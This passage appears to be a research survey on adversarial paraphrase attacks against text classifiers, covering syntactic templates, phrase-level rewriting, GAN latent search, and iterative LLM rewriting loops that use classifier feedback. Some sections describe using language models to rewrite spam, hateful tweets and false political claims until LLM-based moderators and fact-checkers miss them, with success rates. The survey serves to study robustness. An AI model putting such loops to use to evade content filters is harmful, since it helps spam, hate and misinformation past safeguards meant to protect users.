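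Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how often each system fooled the classifier without changing the correct label. On reviews, the estimate is about 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation, and on entailment it is about 26% and 17%. This is good evidence that structural paraphrases expose errors that translation misses. One successful rewrite changed "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall" to "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water". The classifier then no longer recognised that the sentence implies the nearly identical sentence it was paired with. However, the estimate covers only labels, because the workers who checked the adversarial examples did not judge whether they kept the original meaning.

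Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the training data made both classifiers harder to break and hardly changed their ordinary accuracy. Back-translated paraphrases helped on entailment but not on reviews, probably because they add little structural variety. Iyyer and colleagues point out that the training and the attack used the same templates, so the retrained classifiers may still fail on other structures.

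### SynPG: learning without paired sentences

SCPN needs millions of paraphrase pairs, which many languages and subject areas lack. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, trained a similar program, SynPG, on single sentences. They split each training sentence into an unordered collection of its words and a parse without words, and SynPG learned to rebuild the sentence from the two. To paraphrase a sentence, SynPG combines its words with a different parse.

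The shuffling is essential because a network that receives the words in their original order can rebuild the sentence by copying it, and never learns to use the parse. Huang and Chang confirmed this with a version that kept the word order, which copied its input whatever parse they gave it. They also hid 40% of the words at random during training so that SynPG would learn to produce words that were not in its input.

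Discarding word order also discards some meaning. SynPG receives the same words and the same parse for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Huang and Chang acknowledge the problem and rely on the network having learned which words usually go together, which would favour the dog as the biter in both cases.

SynPG's paraphrases are less reliable than back-translated ones. Workers judged 23.7% of its filtered outputs not to be paraphrases and another 32.0% to be ungrammatical, compared with 14.0% and 22.4% for back-translation through German. But SynPG produced a correct paraphrase with the requested structure much more often, in 28.9% of cases compared with 11.0% for back-translation.

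Huang and Chang used SynPG to defend classifiers, though Moraffah and Liu later used it as an attack. They added four SynPG paraphrases of every training example to the data for three tasks, then attacked the retrained classifiers with SCPN. The share of inputs on which the attack succeeded fell from 46.7% to 39.6% on sentiment and from 58.3% to 33.9% on a small entailment task. But ordinary accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4 points on all three tasks, which had not happened with SCPN's own paraphrases. SynPG's many ungrammatical paraphrases may be part of the reason.

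### When the template does not fit the sentence

A template from a fixed list may require something that the sentence lacks. Iyyer and colleagues ran "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" through several templates, and two of the results show the difference between a template that fits the sentence and one that doesn't.

One template, S → SBAR , NP VP, consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. The original already has a subordinate clause, "when the time comes", so SCPN can move it to the front to produce "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". This keeps most of the meaning but changes an impression ("you seem to be") into a prediction ("you'll be").

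The other template is SQ → MD SBARQ, a question that opens with a modal verb such as "can". The original is not a question, so SCPN has to make one up, and it writes "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" This drops the person addressed and the claim about their talent, and asks about hiring a burglar instead. Half of the words still come from the original, which would help the sentence pass a filter that counts shared words.

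A paraphrase that turns a statement into a question may have no correct label. If an attack changes "The cast is a delight" to "Is the cast a delight?", the new sentence doesn't express an opinion, so the attack has not clearly caused an error if the classifier stops calling it positive.

SynPG's outputs have the same weakness. One template turned "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" into "why doesn't she keep her pictures from childhood", and another put "perhaps" in front of the statement. Both templates are among the ten defaults in OpenAttack, a software library for running text attacks. Its version of SCPN returns the first paraphrase that changes the label, without the similarity filter that the original method used. Researchers who use it as a baseline are testing a less selective attack than the one Iyyer and colleagues described.

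Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, later tried to fit the structure to the sentence by deriving possible reorderings from the phrases it already contains, such as moving an "if" clause from the front to the end. A similarity filter rejected 40.6% of SCPN's outputs but only 15.9% of theirs. Part of that gap comes from their newer type of network, since the filter rejected 31.7% of their outputs when they used an LSTM, as SCPN does.

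Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation*, kept the templates but trained a model to predict which one would give the best paraphrase of a given sentence. On one standard dataset, the average similarity between paraphrase and original was 0.57 with random templates, 0.67 with the most frequent template, 0.69 with the model's choice and 0.73 with the structure of a known good paraphrase. An unsuitable template therefore lowers similarity substantially, though choosing the most common one avoids much of the loss.

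### MAYA: rewriting one constituent at a time

MAYA, introduced by Chen, Su and Wei (2021) in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, avoids having to choose an outline by leaving most of the sentence unchanged. It first parses the sentence into constituents, which range from single words to the whole sentence. Three paraphrasing programs rewrite each constituent longer than a word, and MAYA puts each result back in its place. It discards candidates with more grammatical errors than the original and gives priority to the rewrite closest to the original in meaning, as measured by a sentence encoder. It also makes candidates by blanking out one word at a time.

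MAYA then sends all the candidates to the classifier. If any paraphrase changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate with the lowest true-class probability and starts another round from it. If that candidate contains a blank, a language model first proposes ten words to fill it, and MAYA tests them one by one.

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Rewriting the first clause as "There isn't much plot" lowers it to 0.81, and rewriting the second as "it's a delight to watch the cast" lowers it to 0.64. MAYA keeps the second change and parses the new sentence, and rewriting the first clause as well may now be enough to change the label. (The probabilities are invented.)

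Much of MAYA's success comes from changing single words. Against BERT on film reviews, it succeeded on 98.8% of sentences using all its rewrites, but on 51.9% when Chen and colleagues restricted it to phrases. The phrase rewrites can also change facts. In one of their examples, a news story about a team that would "welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse" was rewritten to say that "the Wolf Pack is welcomed to the semifinals". The passive is a legitimate paraphrase, but the rewrite also replaces the venue with semifinals that are not in the original.

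### What the behaviour-cloning version learns

Testing every candidate takes many queries, so Chen and colleagues trained a second model, the agent, to predict which candidate MAYA would select. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded decisions. Training uses a surrogate classifier, a model that the attacker owns and attacks in place of the real target. For each sentence, MAYA queries the surrogate and labels the candidate it selects as correct. The agent, a BERT model, receives the original alongside each candidate and learns to give the labelled one the highest score. During training, the agent continues from its own choice even when MAYA would have selected a different candidate, so it also learns what to do after a mistake.

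In a real attack, the agent ranks the candidates without any queries, and the attacker sends only the top one. Against BERT on film reviews, this reduced the average number of queries from 71.5 to 18.3, while the success rate fell from 97.8% to 94.4%. An untrained agent succeeded on 74.2% of sentences, so training the agent to imitate MAYA's decisions adds about twenty percentage points, and the candidates account for most of the rest.

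At first the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, but a black-box attacker would not normally know the target's architecture. An agent trained against BERT did almost as well on RoBERTa, a related model, as an agent trained for RoBERTa (94.9% versus 95.2%). On an LSTM, it did somewhat worse than an agent trained for the LSTM (92.9% versus 98.0%).

The agent also has a version that needs only labels. If no substitute for a blanked-out word changes the label, this version has no probabilities to show which substitute came closest. It therefore keeps the one that makes the sentence least similar to the original, on the theory that a bigger change is more likely to succeed. That may well be true, but the rule deliberately moves the sentence away from the meaning the attack is supposed to preserve.

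### PLAT: filling phrases in context

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduces PLAT, which also changes one phrase at a time but replaces it by filling a gap instead of paraphrasing as MAYA does. PLAT first masks each phrase in turn to measure how far the true-class probability drops, and starts with the phrase that causes the largest drop. It removes that phrase and uses BART, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to generate 5,000 replacements that fit the surrounding words. After filtering these, it keeps the one that gives the lowest true-class probability, and moves on to the next phrase if the predicted label has not changed.

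The filter is meant to preserve the correct label. Lei and colleagues trained a language model on the texts of each class, and for a new phrase b in a text of class y they compute

$$R = \frac{L_y(b)}{\max_{y' \neq y} L_{y'}(b)}$$

where L_y(b) is the likelihood of b according to the model for class y. PLAT drops any phrase with a ratio below 1. Suppose the gap is in a positive restaurant review. If "delicious" has a likelihood of 0.020 under the positive model and 0.004 under the negative one, its ratio is 5 and it passes. If "inedible" has 0.001 and 0.010, its ratio is 0.1 and PLAT rejects it.

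Lei and colleagues criticize MAYA for needing separate modules for words and phrases, paraphrasing each constituent without regard to the words around it, and having nothing to stop it from distorting the text. Their best example supports the second criticism. In a review complaining that the food "has really plummeted over the past year", MAYA changed the quoted phrase to "has really last year was a big one for the fall". The third criticism goes too far, since MAYA checks grammar and favors rewrites similar to the original. However, it sets no minimum similarity, so it can still choose a bad rewrite when the alternatives are worse.

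PLAT's own method has a corresponding weakness. BART's input doesn't include the phrase being replaced, so nothing directs the replacement towards the same meaning. PLAT changed a review that began "Excellent food at this out of the way place" to "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place". The new opening is fluent and positive, but it no longer mentions the food.

Human judges rated 100 successful attacks from each method on Yelp reviews. They found that PLAT preserved the label in 77.1% of cases and MAYA in 53.5%. PLAT preserved the meaning in only 39.8%, and no method in the comparison reached 40%. PLAT changed the classifier's prediction for 98.4% of the reviews it attacked, so its success rate would be roughly 39% if only attacks that preserve the meaning count.

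MAYA's 53.5% comes from a stricter test than the one by Chen and colleagues, in which people gave the correct label to 84% of MAYA's altered sentences and 88% of the originals. Chen and colleagues had people classify the whole sentence, whereas Lei and colleagues asked whether any edit had reversed the sentiment of the part it changed. A long positive review can contain one reversed phrase and still be positive overall. The two studies also used different reviews.

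It is also unclear how much of PLAT's advantage comes from the filter, because Lei and colleagues did not ask people to judge attacks made without it. Instead, they trained classifiers only on adversarial examples with their original labels, reasoning that wrong labels would hurt accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher with the filter (88.8%) than without it (87.3%).

### How each method uses the classifier's replies

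| Method | Where the candidates come from | What the classifier's replies determine |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN and SynPG | A list of templates | Nothing while the program writes; labels can show afterwards which paraphrase worked |
| MAYA | Rewrites of each constituent | Which candidate to keep and rewrite next |
| MAYA's agent | The same rewrites | Whether the chosen candidate worked and, if probabilities are available, which word fills a blank |
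| PLAT | Phrases that fit a gap | Which phrase to replace first and which replacement to keep |

Moraffah and Liu classify SCPN as blind, while Chen and colleagues classify it as decision-based because the attacker checks the labels of the finished paraphrases. The set of sentences is the same under both classifications. Iyyer and colleagues suggested that the classifier's outputs might one day guide the choice of template.

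The standard versions of MAYA and PLAT both need the target model's output probabilities, so they are vulnerable to defences that disturb those probabilities, such as the one in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). Both attacks can also require many queries. PLAT scores every replacement that passes its filter, so a single phrase may take thousands of queries, although it still succeeded on 92.2% of reviews with 100 suggestions per phrase.

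Moraffah and Liu's objection to picking from finished paraphrases applies to MAYA within a round. But each round starts from the paraphrase chosen in the previous one, so the target model's replies influence which sentences MAYA writes later. Its paraphrasing programs still cannot use those replies to write better paraphrases.

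## Paraphrases written by large language models

Unlike MAYA's paraphrasing programs, a large language model can use the classifier's output when it writes a paraphrase, because the attacker can add that output to the prompt as text. The attacker can give the model the original sentence, the last attempt and its result, such as "still positive, 81%", and ask for a better attempt.

The attacker also needs much less preparation, since a general-purpose language model can reorder clauses, change vocabulary and adjust tone without SCPN's templates or paired training sentences. It can handle longer texts too. Ribeiro and colleagues back-translated only single sentences, but in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote personal stories of about 500 characters.

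### Rewriting in rounds

Most of these attacks repeat four steps.

1. The writer, a language model, rewrites the original text.
2. The attacker sends the rewrite to the target classifier and records the label or the probabilities.
3. A similarity judge, often the same language model with different instructions, checks whether the rewrite still means the same as the original.
4. If the rewrite fails either test, the attacker adds the result to the writer's input and asks for another, until the queries run out.

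The next rewrite is therefore a sample from a distribution that depends on everything tried so far:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, h_t)$$

Here P is the writer's probability distribution over texts, x is the original, and h_t is the record of the first t rewrites and their results. Suppose the invented film review again starts with a 0.90 probability of being positive. One rewrite that puts the cast first lowers the probability to 0.70, and another that shortens the remark about the plot raises it to 0.93. With both results in its input, the writer can keep the first change and drop the second.

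When a language model is given the target's replies to its earlier paraphrases, each reply changes the probabilities of the sentences it generates next, even though the search space is still discrete. This weakens the claim that an attacker needs a continuous space to use class probabilities to generate candidates. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a search of this kind against a language model that grades scientific papers. The paraphrasing model receives earlier paraphrases of a paper's abstract with their scores, and proposes new ones. The attack drops any that are too dissimilar from the original or much less fluent.

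However, the language model may infer the wrong reason why one rewrite in the record worked better than another. Its inference is only a guess, unlike a gradient, which gives the direction in which a loss falls fastest.

### Success against classifiers that are language models

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, language models that can classify text from a task description without further training. They tried to get harmful texts past the classifier, using only its labels and up to eight rounds of feedback. In the fuller of their two attacks, one copy of a language model generates a possible explanation for the target's label, a second turns the explanation into advice, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks its similarity to the original.

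| Texts to get past the classifier | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B attacks Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o attacks Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 100.0% | 60.9% |

PromptAttack, an earlier attack that gives a language model fixed instructions, never succeeded more than 1.2% of the time on the same targets. Sultana and colleagues also tested a version in which the writer gets no analysis, only whether its text fooled the target and passed the judge. Against GPT-4o, this version cost about a fifth as much as the full attack and came within five percentage points of its success rate on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, spam text messages, it succeeded only half as often as the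 full attack.

The highest figures are the least convincing, because the rewriting may have removed the offensive content. Sultana and colleagues noticed that the rewritten tweets and comments were less aggressive than the originals. In one example, the writer followed advice to remove the offensive language by replacing an insult with "this person". A classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. The successful tweets also got past a separate hate-speech classifier every time, as one would expect if they were no longer hateful.

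The spam results are better evidence, since a message can advertise the same thing in less suspicious words. But the language model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put them back before using the message, which might change the classifier's output.

Automated fact-checkers are harder targets because they search for evidence and compare it with the claim, rather than relying on the claim's wording alone. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) attacked four such systems with ten queries per claim. The systems replied only "true" or "false". GPT-4o rewrote the claims, and a second GPT-4o agent revised the first one's instructions after each failure. The 500 claims came from a collection of political statements checked by PolitiFact, most of them false.

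| System | Accuracy before the attack | Best of four word- or character-level attacks | Language model without revision | Language model with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL (uses Qwen2-VL-72B) | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (uses GPT-4o-mini) | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity (uses Sonar) | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster (an older system) | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

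The last three columns give attack success rates. Against the three systems built on language models, the attack succeeded on between a fifth and two-fifths of claims, a high rate for an attack that used ten queries and no probabilities. The ClaimBuster result is less informative because the system often returned "not enough information" for a rewritten claim, and Bethany and Chiang counted that as an error.

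The comparison with the older attacks, such as TextFooler, is unfair. Those attacks need probabilities, so Bethany and Chiang ran them on a surrogate classifier that does not look up evidence, while the language model received replies from the real systems.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents the same attack with the same success rates, so it is not an independent replication. It also reports a cost of roughly 30 to 50 cents per claim and margins of error of 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points for the three newer systems. Those margins assume 500 claims, but a success rate covers only the claims that a system got right before the attack. ICL got about 356 right, which widens its margin from 4.0 to about 4.8 points.

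Bethany and colleagues associate resistance to the attack with higher accuracy, among other properties. But Verifact was easier to fool than ICL despite being more accurate, and four systems are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of their other differences.

### How much the classifier's replies help

The version without revision also gets ten attempts per claim, but the writer's instructions never change. Learning from failures raised the full attack's success rate above this version's by 4.4 percentage points against Verifact, 5.4 against Perplexity and 10.2 against ICL. Repeated attempts with the same instructions therefore accounted for about two-thirds or more of the full attack's success.

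A longer record seems to help. The success rate against ICL was 30.4% when the second agent received all the attempts and 25.0% when it received only the latest. The record includes numerical similarity scores for every rewrite as well as labels, so even when the target returns only labels, the writer can learn whether it is getting closer to an acceptable paraphrase.

Pfründer and colleagues gave the language model probabilities as well. As the target, they trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones. Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts to change each story's label, and received the label and its probability after each attempt. People recruited online did the same task with the same feedback.

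Llama got the classifier to label invented stories as true in 90.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for the human attackers. It achieved much of this success without feedback from the classifier. When simply asked to paraphrase, with no mention of the classifier, Llama changed the label of 35.4% of the invented stories at the first attempt. With the adversarial instructions, its first attempt succeeded in 53.8% of cases. The rise from 53.8% to 90.6% reflects both feedback and up to nine more tries, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

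In the opposite direction, Llama made true stories read as invented in only 4.2% of cases, while the human attackers succeeded in 52.2%. Llama's rewrites had features associated with truthful stories whichever label it was aiming for. The human results show that successful rewrites existed, but Llama gave them too little probability to produce them within ten attempts. So although a language model can in principle write any sentence, in practice it searches a much smaller space, and feedback may not be enough to move it beyond that space.

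### Language models as similarity judges

Sultana and colleagues had good reason to replace the usual similarity measures with a language model. They compared a sentence calling a project "a complete success" that exceeded all expectations with one calling it "a complete failure" that fell short of them. The two sentences had a USE similarity of 0.82 and a BERTScore of 0.96, but GPT-4o rated their similarity as 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

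The attacker has to choose a threshold, the lowest acceptable score. A higher threshold rules out more of the distorted rewrites but also leaves the writer fewer ways to fool the target within the limit of eight rounds. When Sultana and colleagues raised the threshold from 5 to 7, Llama's success on spam text messages fell from 62.9% to 40.6%, and GPT-4o's on false political claims fell from 70.9% to 59.5%. On hateful tweets, GPT-4o's success rose slightly, which they attribute to random variation in its output. They also report GPT-4o's success on toxic comments at a threshold of 7 as both 75% and 69%, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

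A score of 7 is not equivalent across judges. Llama-3-70B scored every text pair 1, 2, or at least 6. It also gave high scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original, so Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge. On hateful tweets, Llama gave its own successful rewrites an average score of 7.7, while their average USE similarity was 0.10. USE can be wrong, as the example about the project shows, but a gap that large is a reason to have people read the sentences.

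Bethany and Chiang required every rewrite to pass four checks. GPT-4o checked that the central claim was unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini checked that the text was coherent. The rewrite also needed a BERTScore of at least 0.77 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.61, computed with MPNet, a sentence encoder comparable to USE. To set the two numerical thresholds, they asked three graduate students to judge 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. They then picked thresholds at which the four checks together accepted no pair that the students had rejected, though the checks also rejected many pairs that the students considered acceptable.

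This procedure is more careful than adopting a threshold from an earlier paper, but it does not establish that the successful attacks preserve meaning, because an attack selects for the judge's mistakes, just as it selects for back-translation's. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 of 1,000 rewrites are faithful. The judge passes all of these and 20 of the 200 unfaithful ones, so 2.4% of the rewrites it passes are unfaithful. If 5% of the faithful rewrites and 60% of the unfaithful ones that passed change the target's label, the attack produces 40 faithful successes and 12 unfaithful ones, so 23% of its successes are unfaithful.

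Measuring that share requires people to read the successful rewrites. Bethany and Chiang say that human evaluation validated their attack, but Bethany and colleagues later acknowledged that no one had rated the successful rewrites.

Pfründer and colleagues had people check the final rewrites. About three raters per text judged whether it followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites did no worse than the originals, while the human attackers' rewrites did worse, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated ones. This suggests that Llama kept the gist of the stories, but the check could miss smaller changes because a short summary leaves out most details. In one example, the original story mentions picking up a niece "around 9am", and Llama's version leaves out the time.

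The judge may also miss the same changes in meaning as the writer. In the attacks by Sultana and colleagues, the same model writes and judges, and in two of the three comparisons it is also the target. If GPT-4o fails to detect a certain kind of change in meaning, it may make that change when writing and then approve it when judging. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that the two numerical measures reduce it because they come from unrelated models. The measures help catch rewrites that drift off topic, but measures of this kind can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings.

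The best evidence for language-model judges is their agreement with people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a Gemini model's judgements of equivalence with those of two annotators on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one annotator, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The model was therefore about as reliable as another person. But people often disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. Bethany and Chiang's three students agreed with each other to a similar degree (0.61 on a related measure).

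Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the judges are asked to count as the same. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o to test label preservation, meaning whether an adversarial text still belongs to its original class. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its paraphraser by reinforcement learning and uses a five-point scale on which a text can score 4 even if minor factual details differ. As with the replacement rules, this tolerance may be acceptable for film reviews but not for factual claims.

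### Hedges and omissions that change the claim

Bethany and Chiang's successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues call these changes stylistic, but in several of the published examples the rewrite makes a different claim from the original.

In one example, the original claim is that "they" passed the flu off as COVID-19, and the rewrite begins "There is a narrative suggesting that" flu cases were classified this way. The original is false, but the rewrite may well be true, because it claims only that some people tell this story. In another, a false claim that a senator voted to "slash Medicare spending" became a claim that the senator had backed measures that "could impact Medicare allocations". A fact-checker that labels either rewrite "true"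 has not clearly made a mistake. The annotators' guidelines allowed differences in style and level of detail as long as the core claim stayed the same, and annotators could easily mistake a hedge for a difference in style.

Sultana and colleagues' rewrites have the same problem. One changed a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee into a claim that he "supported" it. The topic, the people and most of the words are the same, so a similarity score will be high, but checking the new claim requires different evidence.

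*AtomEval* (2026) re-evaluates language-model rewrites of false claims and counts a success only if the rewrite still makes the same false statement. In the most extreme case, where the rewriting weakened or removed factual details, the success rate fell from 78.40% to 0.27%, which means nearly all the apparent successes had changed the claim. Success rates for other ways of rewriting fell less.

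Hedging a claim can affect a fact-checker even when the meaning stays the same. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tests systems that check claims against both text and images. Hedged rewrites changed the systems' confidence significantly, while rewrites that made claims sound more certain had a weaker effect. A check flagged up to 26.3% of the rewrites in one condition as possibly changing the meaning, but the pattern remained after the researchers removed the flagged rewrites. So some of the success of hedged rewrites probably reflects a real weakness in the classifiers.

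Bethany and Chiang propose a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before the fact-checker processes it. This cut the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%, for example from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL. The simplifier removes ambiguous qualifiers, so the defence may work partly by turning a hedged claim back into the original. It could also remove a hedge that the claim needs, for example by changing "may cause" to "causes".

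A better judge would have to treat a change in how strongly a text asserts something as a change in meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) argues that a meaning check should catch such a change however the surrounding text is worded. The judge has to be strict because the rest of the loop works just as well for changing the meaning on purpose. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model also revises a text in response to a classifier's confidence, but the aim is a counterfactual, a minimally edited text that really belongs to another class. An attack with a lenient judge will also produce some counterfactuals and wrongly count them as classifier errors.

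### Dependence on particular models

An attack's success also depends on which language model writes the paraphrases. Pfründer and colleagues tested three models under identical conditions and measured the largest drop in the classifier's confidence for each story. On invented stories, the average drop was 60 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 46 for Gemma 4 and 35 for Qwen 3. On true stories, Qwen 3 caused the largest average drop, 17 points, compared with about 10 for each of the others. A classifier that withstands paraphrases from one model may therefore still be vulnerable to those from another.

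Bethany and colleagues also point out that commercial models change without notice, and the success rates in their paper come from a single run with the version of GPT-4o available at the time. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models can fool current classifiers.

Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to grow stronger as language models improve, but the same improvements should also help the classifiers. Their results do not settle whether better models make the attack more successful. With a similarity threshold of 7, GPT-4o's paraphrases fooled Llama-3-70B more often than Llama's own did on spam text messages (53.1% versus 40.6%), but much less often on toxic comments and false political claims. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases in that comparison, and a stricter judge can lower the success rate even if the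 writer is better.

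## Searching the latent space of a GAN

Every attack described so far changes a sentence's words directly. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) instead converts the sentence into a latent vector, a list of 100 numbers, changes the numbers slightly, and uses a generative model to turn them back into a sentence. If the model has learned to write only natural sentences, any change to the numbers should produce one, and a small change should produce a sentence close to the original. The attacker looks for the closest vector whose sentence gets a different label.

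"Generating Natural Adversarial Examples" argues that earlier adversarial examples would probably never occur in a deployed classifier's input. Deleting words or adding noise to an image may fool a model, but the developer learns little from it about the mistakes the model will make on ordinary inputs.

The method needs only a large collection of unlabelled sentences of the right kind, not synonym lists, templates or paraphrase pairs. It is decision-based, so it works even on models without gradients. The goal can also be something other than a changed label. In October 2017, Zhao and colleagues used the same search to find English sentences from which Google Translate dropped a verb. The German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

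### The generator and its critic

A GAN trains two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the critic learns to tell these data from real data. The generator improves by learning to produce data that the critic finds harder to tell from real data.

Early GANs were difficult to train because a critic that separated real from artificial data perfectly provided no information the generator could use to improve. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) addressed this by switching to the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, to measure the difference between real and generated data. If each distribution is a heap of earth, the distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

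Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line and the generated data along a parallel line. If the generator narrows the gap between the lines from 0.5 to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance also falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN used, is the same for both gaps and drops to zero only when the lines coincide, so it gives the generator no signal that it is getting closer.

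With G for the generator and C for the critic, the training objective is

$$\min_G \max_C\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))]$$

Here x is a real example, z is a random vector, and 𝔼 is the average. The critic is trained to score real examples higher than generated ones, and the generator is trained to close the gap. The largest achievable gap matches the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor, only if the critic's score doesn't change too steeply with its input. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this by keeping every weight of the critic between −0.01 and 0.01. They called this a "clearly terrible way" to do so, but it made training more stable.

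### Turning sentences into points

Text, unlike an image, can't change by tiny amounts, so a text generator's output can't be adjusted slightly to test whether the critic's score rises.

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by applying the GAN to numerical codes for sentences instead of the sentences themselves. An encoder turns each sentence into a code, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from it. The generator produces artificial codes from random vectors, and the critic compares them with the codes of real sentences. The encoder also trains against the critic, which brings the real and artificial codes closer together.

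This made the decoder's output more fluent, though still less fluent than text from an ordinary language model. A language model trained on real sentences had a perplexity of 44.3 on the new model's samples, compared with 87.8 for a plain autoencoder's and 18.8 for another language model's. A fluent output may also differ from the input. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues scrambled "Pets galloping down the street" and passed it through the model, it returned "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine".

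The attack uses codes of 300 numbers, which the generator produces from latent vectors of 100. But the generator works in only one direction, and the attacker starts with a sentence, not a vector. Zhao and colleagues therefore train another network, the inverter, to convert a code into the latent vector that would produce it. If c is the code of a real sentence and I is the inverter, the inverter learns to minimise

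$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert G(I(c)) - c \rVert + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\text{JSD}(z,\ I(G(z)))]$$

The first term measures how much the code of a real sentence changes when it is converted to a latent vector and back. The second term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare random vectors with the vectors recovered by generating codes from them and inverting those codes. This encourages the inverter to return vectors that follow the same normal distribution as those used to train the generator.

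Errors by the inverter affect the whole search. If its vector for "The man is walking his dog" decodes to "The man is walking his horse", the search starts from the wrong sentence and measures every distance from there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the inverter's accuracy is important and found that adjusting its vector for each input could improve the results.

### Two ways to find the nearest adversary

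In the following definition, I(x) is the latent vector of the sentence x, and G(z) is the sentence that the generator and decoder produce from z. F is the classifier. The attack looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(z)) \neq F(x)$$

and returns the sentence G(z\*). Most attacks search for a classifier error and use similarity as a constraint. This one minimises the distance from the original and uses the changed label as the constraint.

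The simpler search works outwards from the original in thin shells.

1. Choose 100 random points no more than 0.01 from the original's latent vector.
2. Decode each point and send the sentence to the classifier.
3. If any label changes, return the closest point that changed it.
4. Otherwise, repeat with points between 0.01 and 0.02 away, then between 0.02 and 0.03, and so on.

In a made-up example with a two-dimensional latent space, the original sentence is at (0.40, 0.30) and the label changes wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.70. The nearest adversary is therefore just over 0.30 away, and the first thirty shells contain none. In the next shell, the points (0.704, 0.330) and (0.702, 0.350) both change the label. They are 0.305 and 0.306 from the original, so the search returns the first. If the attacker sends every sentence to the target model, the search takes 3,100 queries.

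The second search goes from coarse to fine. It might begin with 100 points at distances of up to 1.00 and find the closest adversary at 0.42. It then tries 100 points within 0.42, which might bring the distance down to 0.33, and the next round might reach 0.31. If a round finds nothing, the search raises the lower limit to the middle of the range, in this case 0.155, so that the next points are closer together. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search checks thin shells closer to the original until a set number in a row contain no adversary. This example might take about twelve rounds, or 1,200 queries. Zhao and colleagues found this search about four times as fast as the first, with similar results.

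They also state that both searches are guaranteed to find an adversary, though not necessarily the nearest one. But the first search never ends if the generator can't produce any sentence that changes the label, and the second fails if its initial range is too narrow.

The adversary may also be much farther from the original input than necessary. In two dimensions, 100 points spread evenly round a ring are less than four degrees apart, but in 100 dimensions the same number leaves almost every direction untested. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) followed gradients through a latent space of images and found smaller visible changes than Zhao and colleagues had, which suggests that the untested directions matter. But a black-box attacker doesn't have the target's gradients.

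### Distances in the entailment experiment

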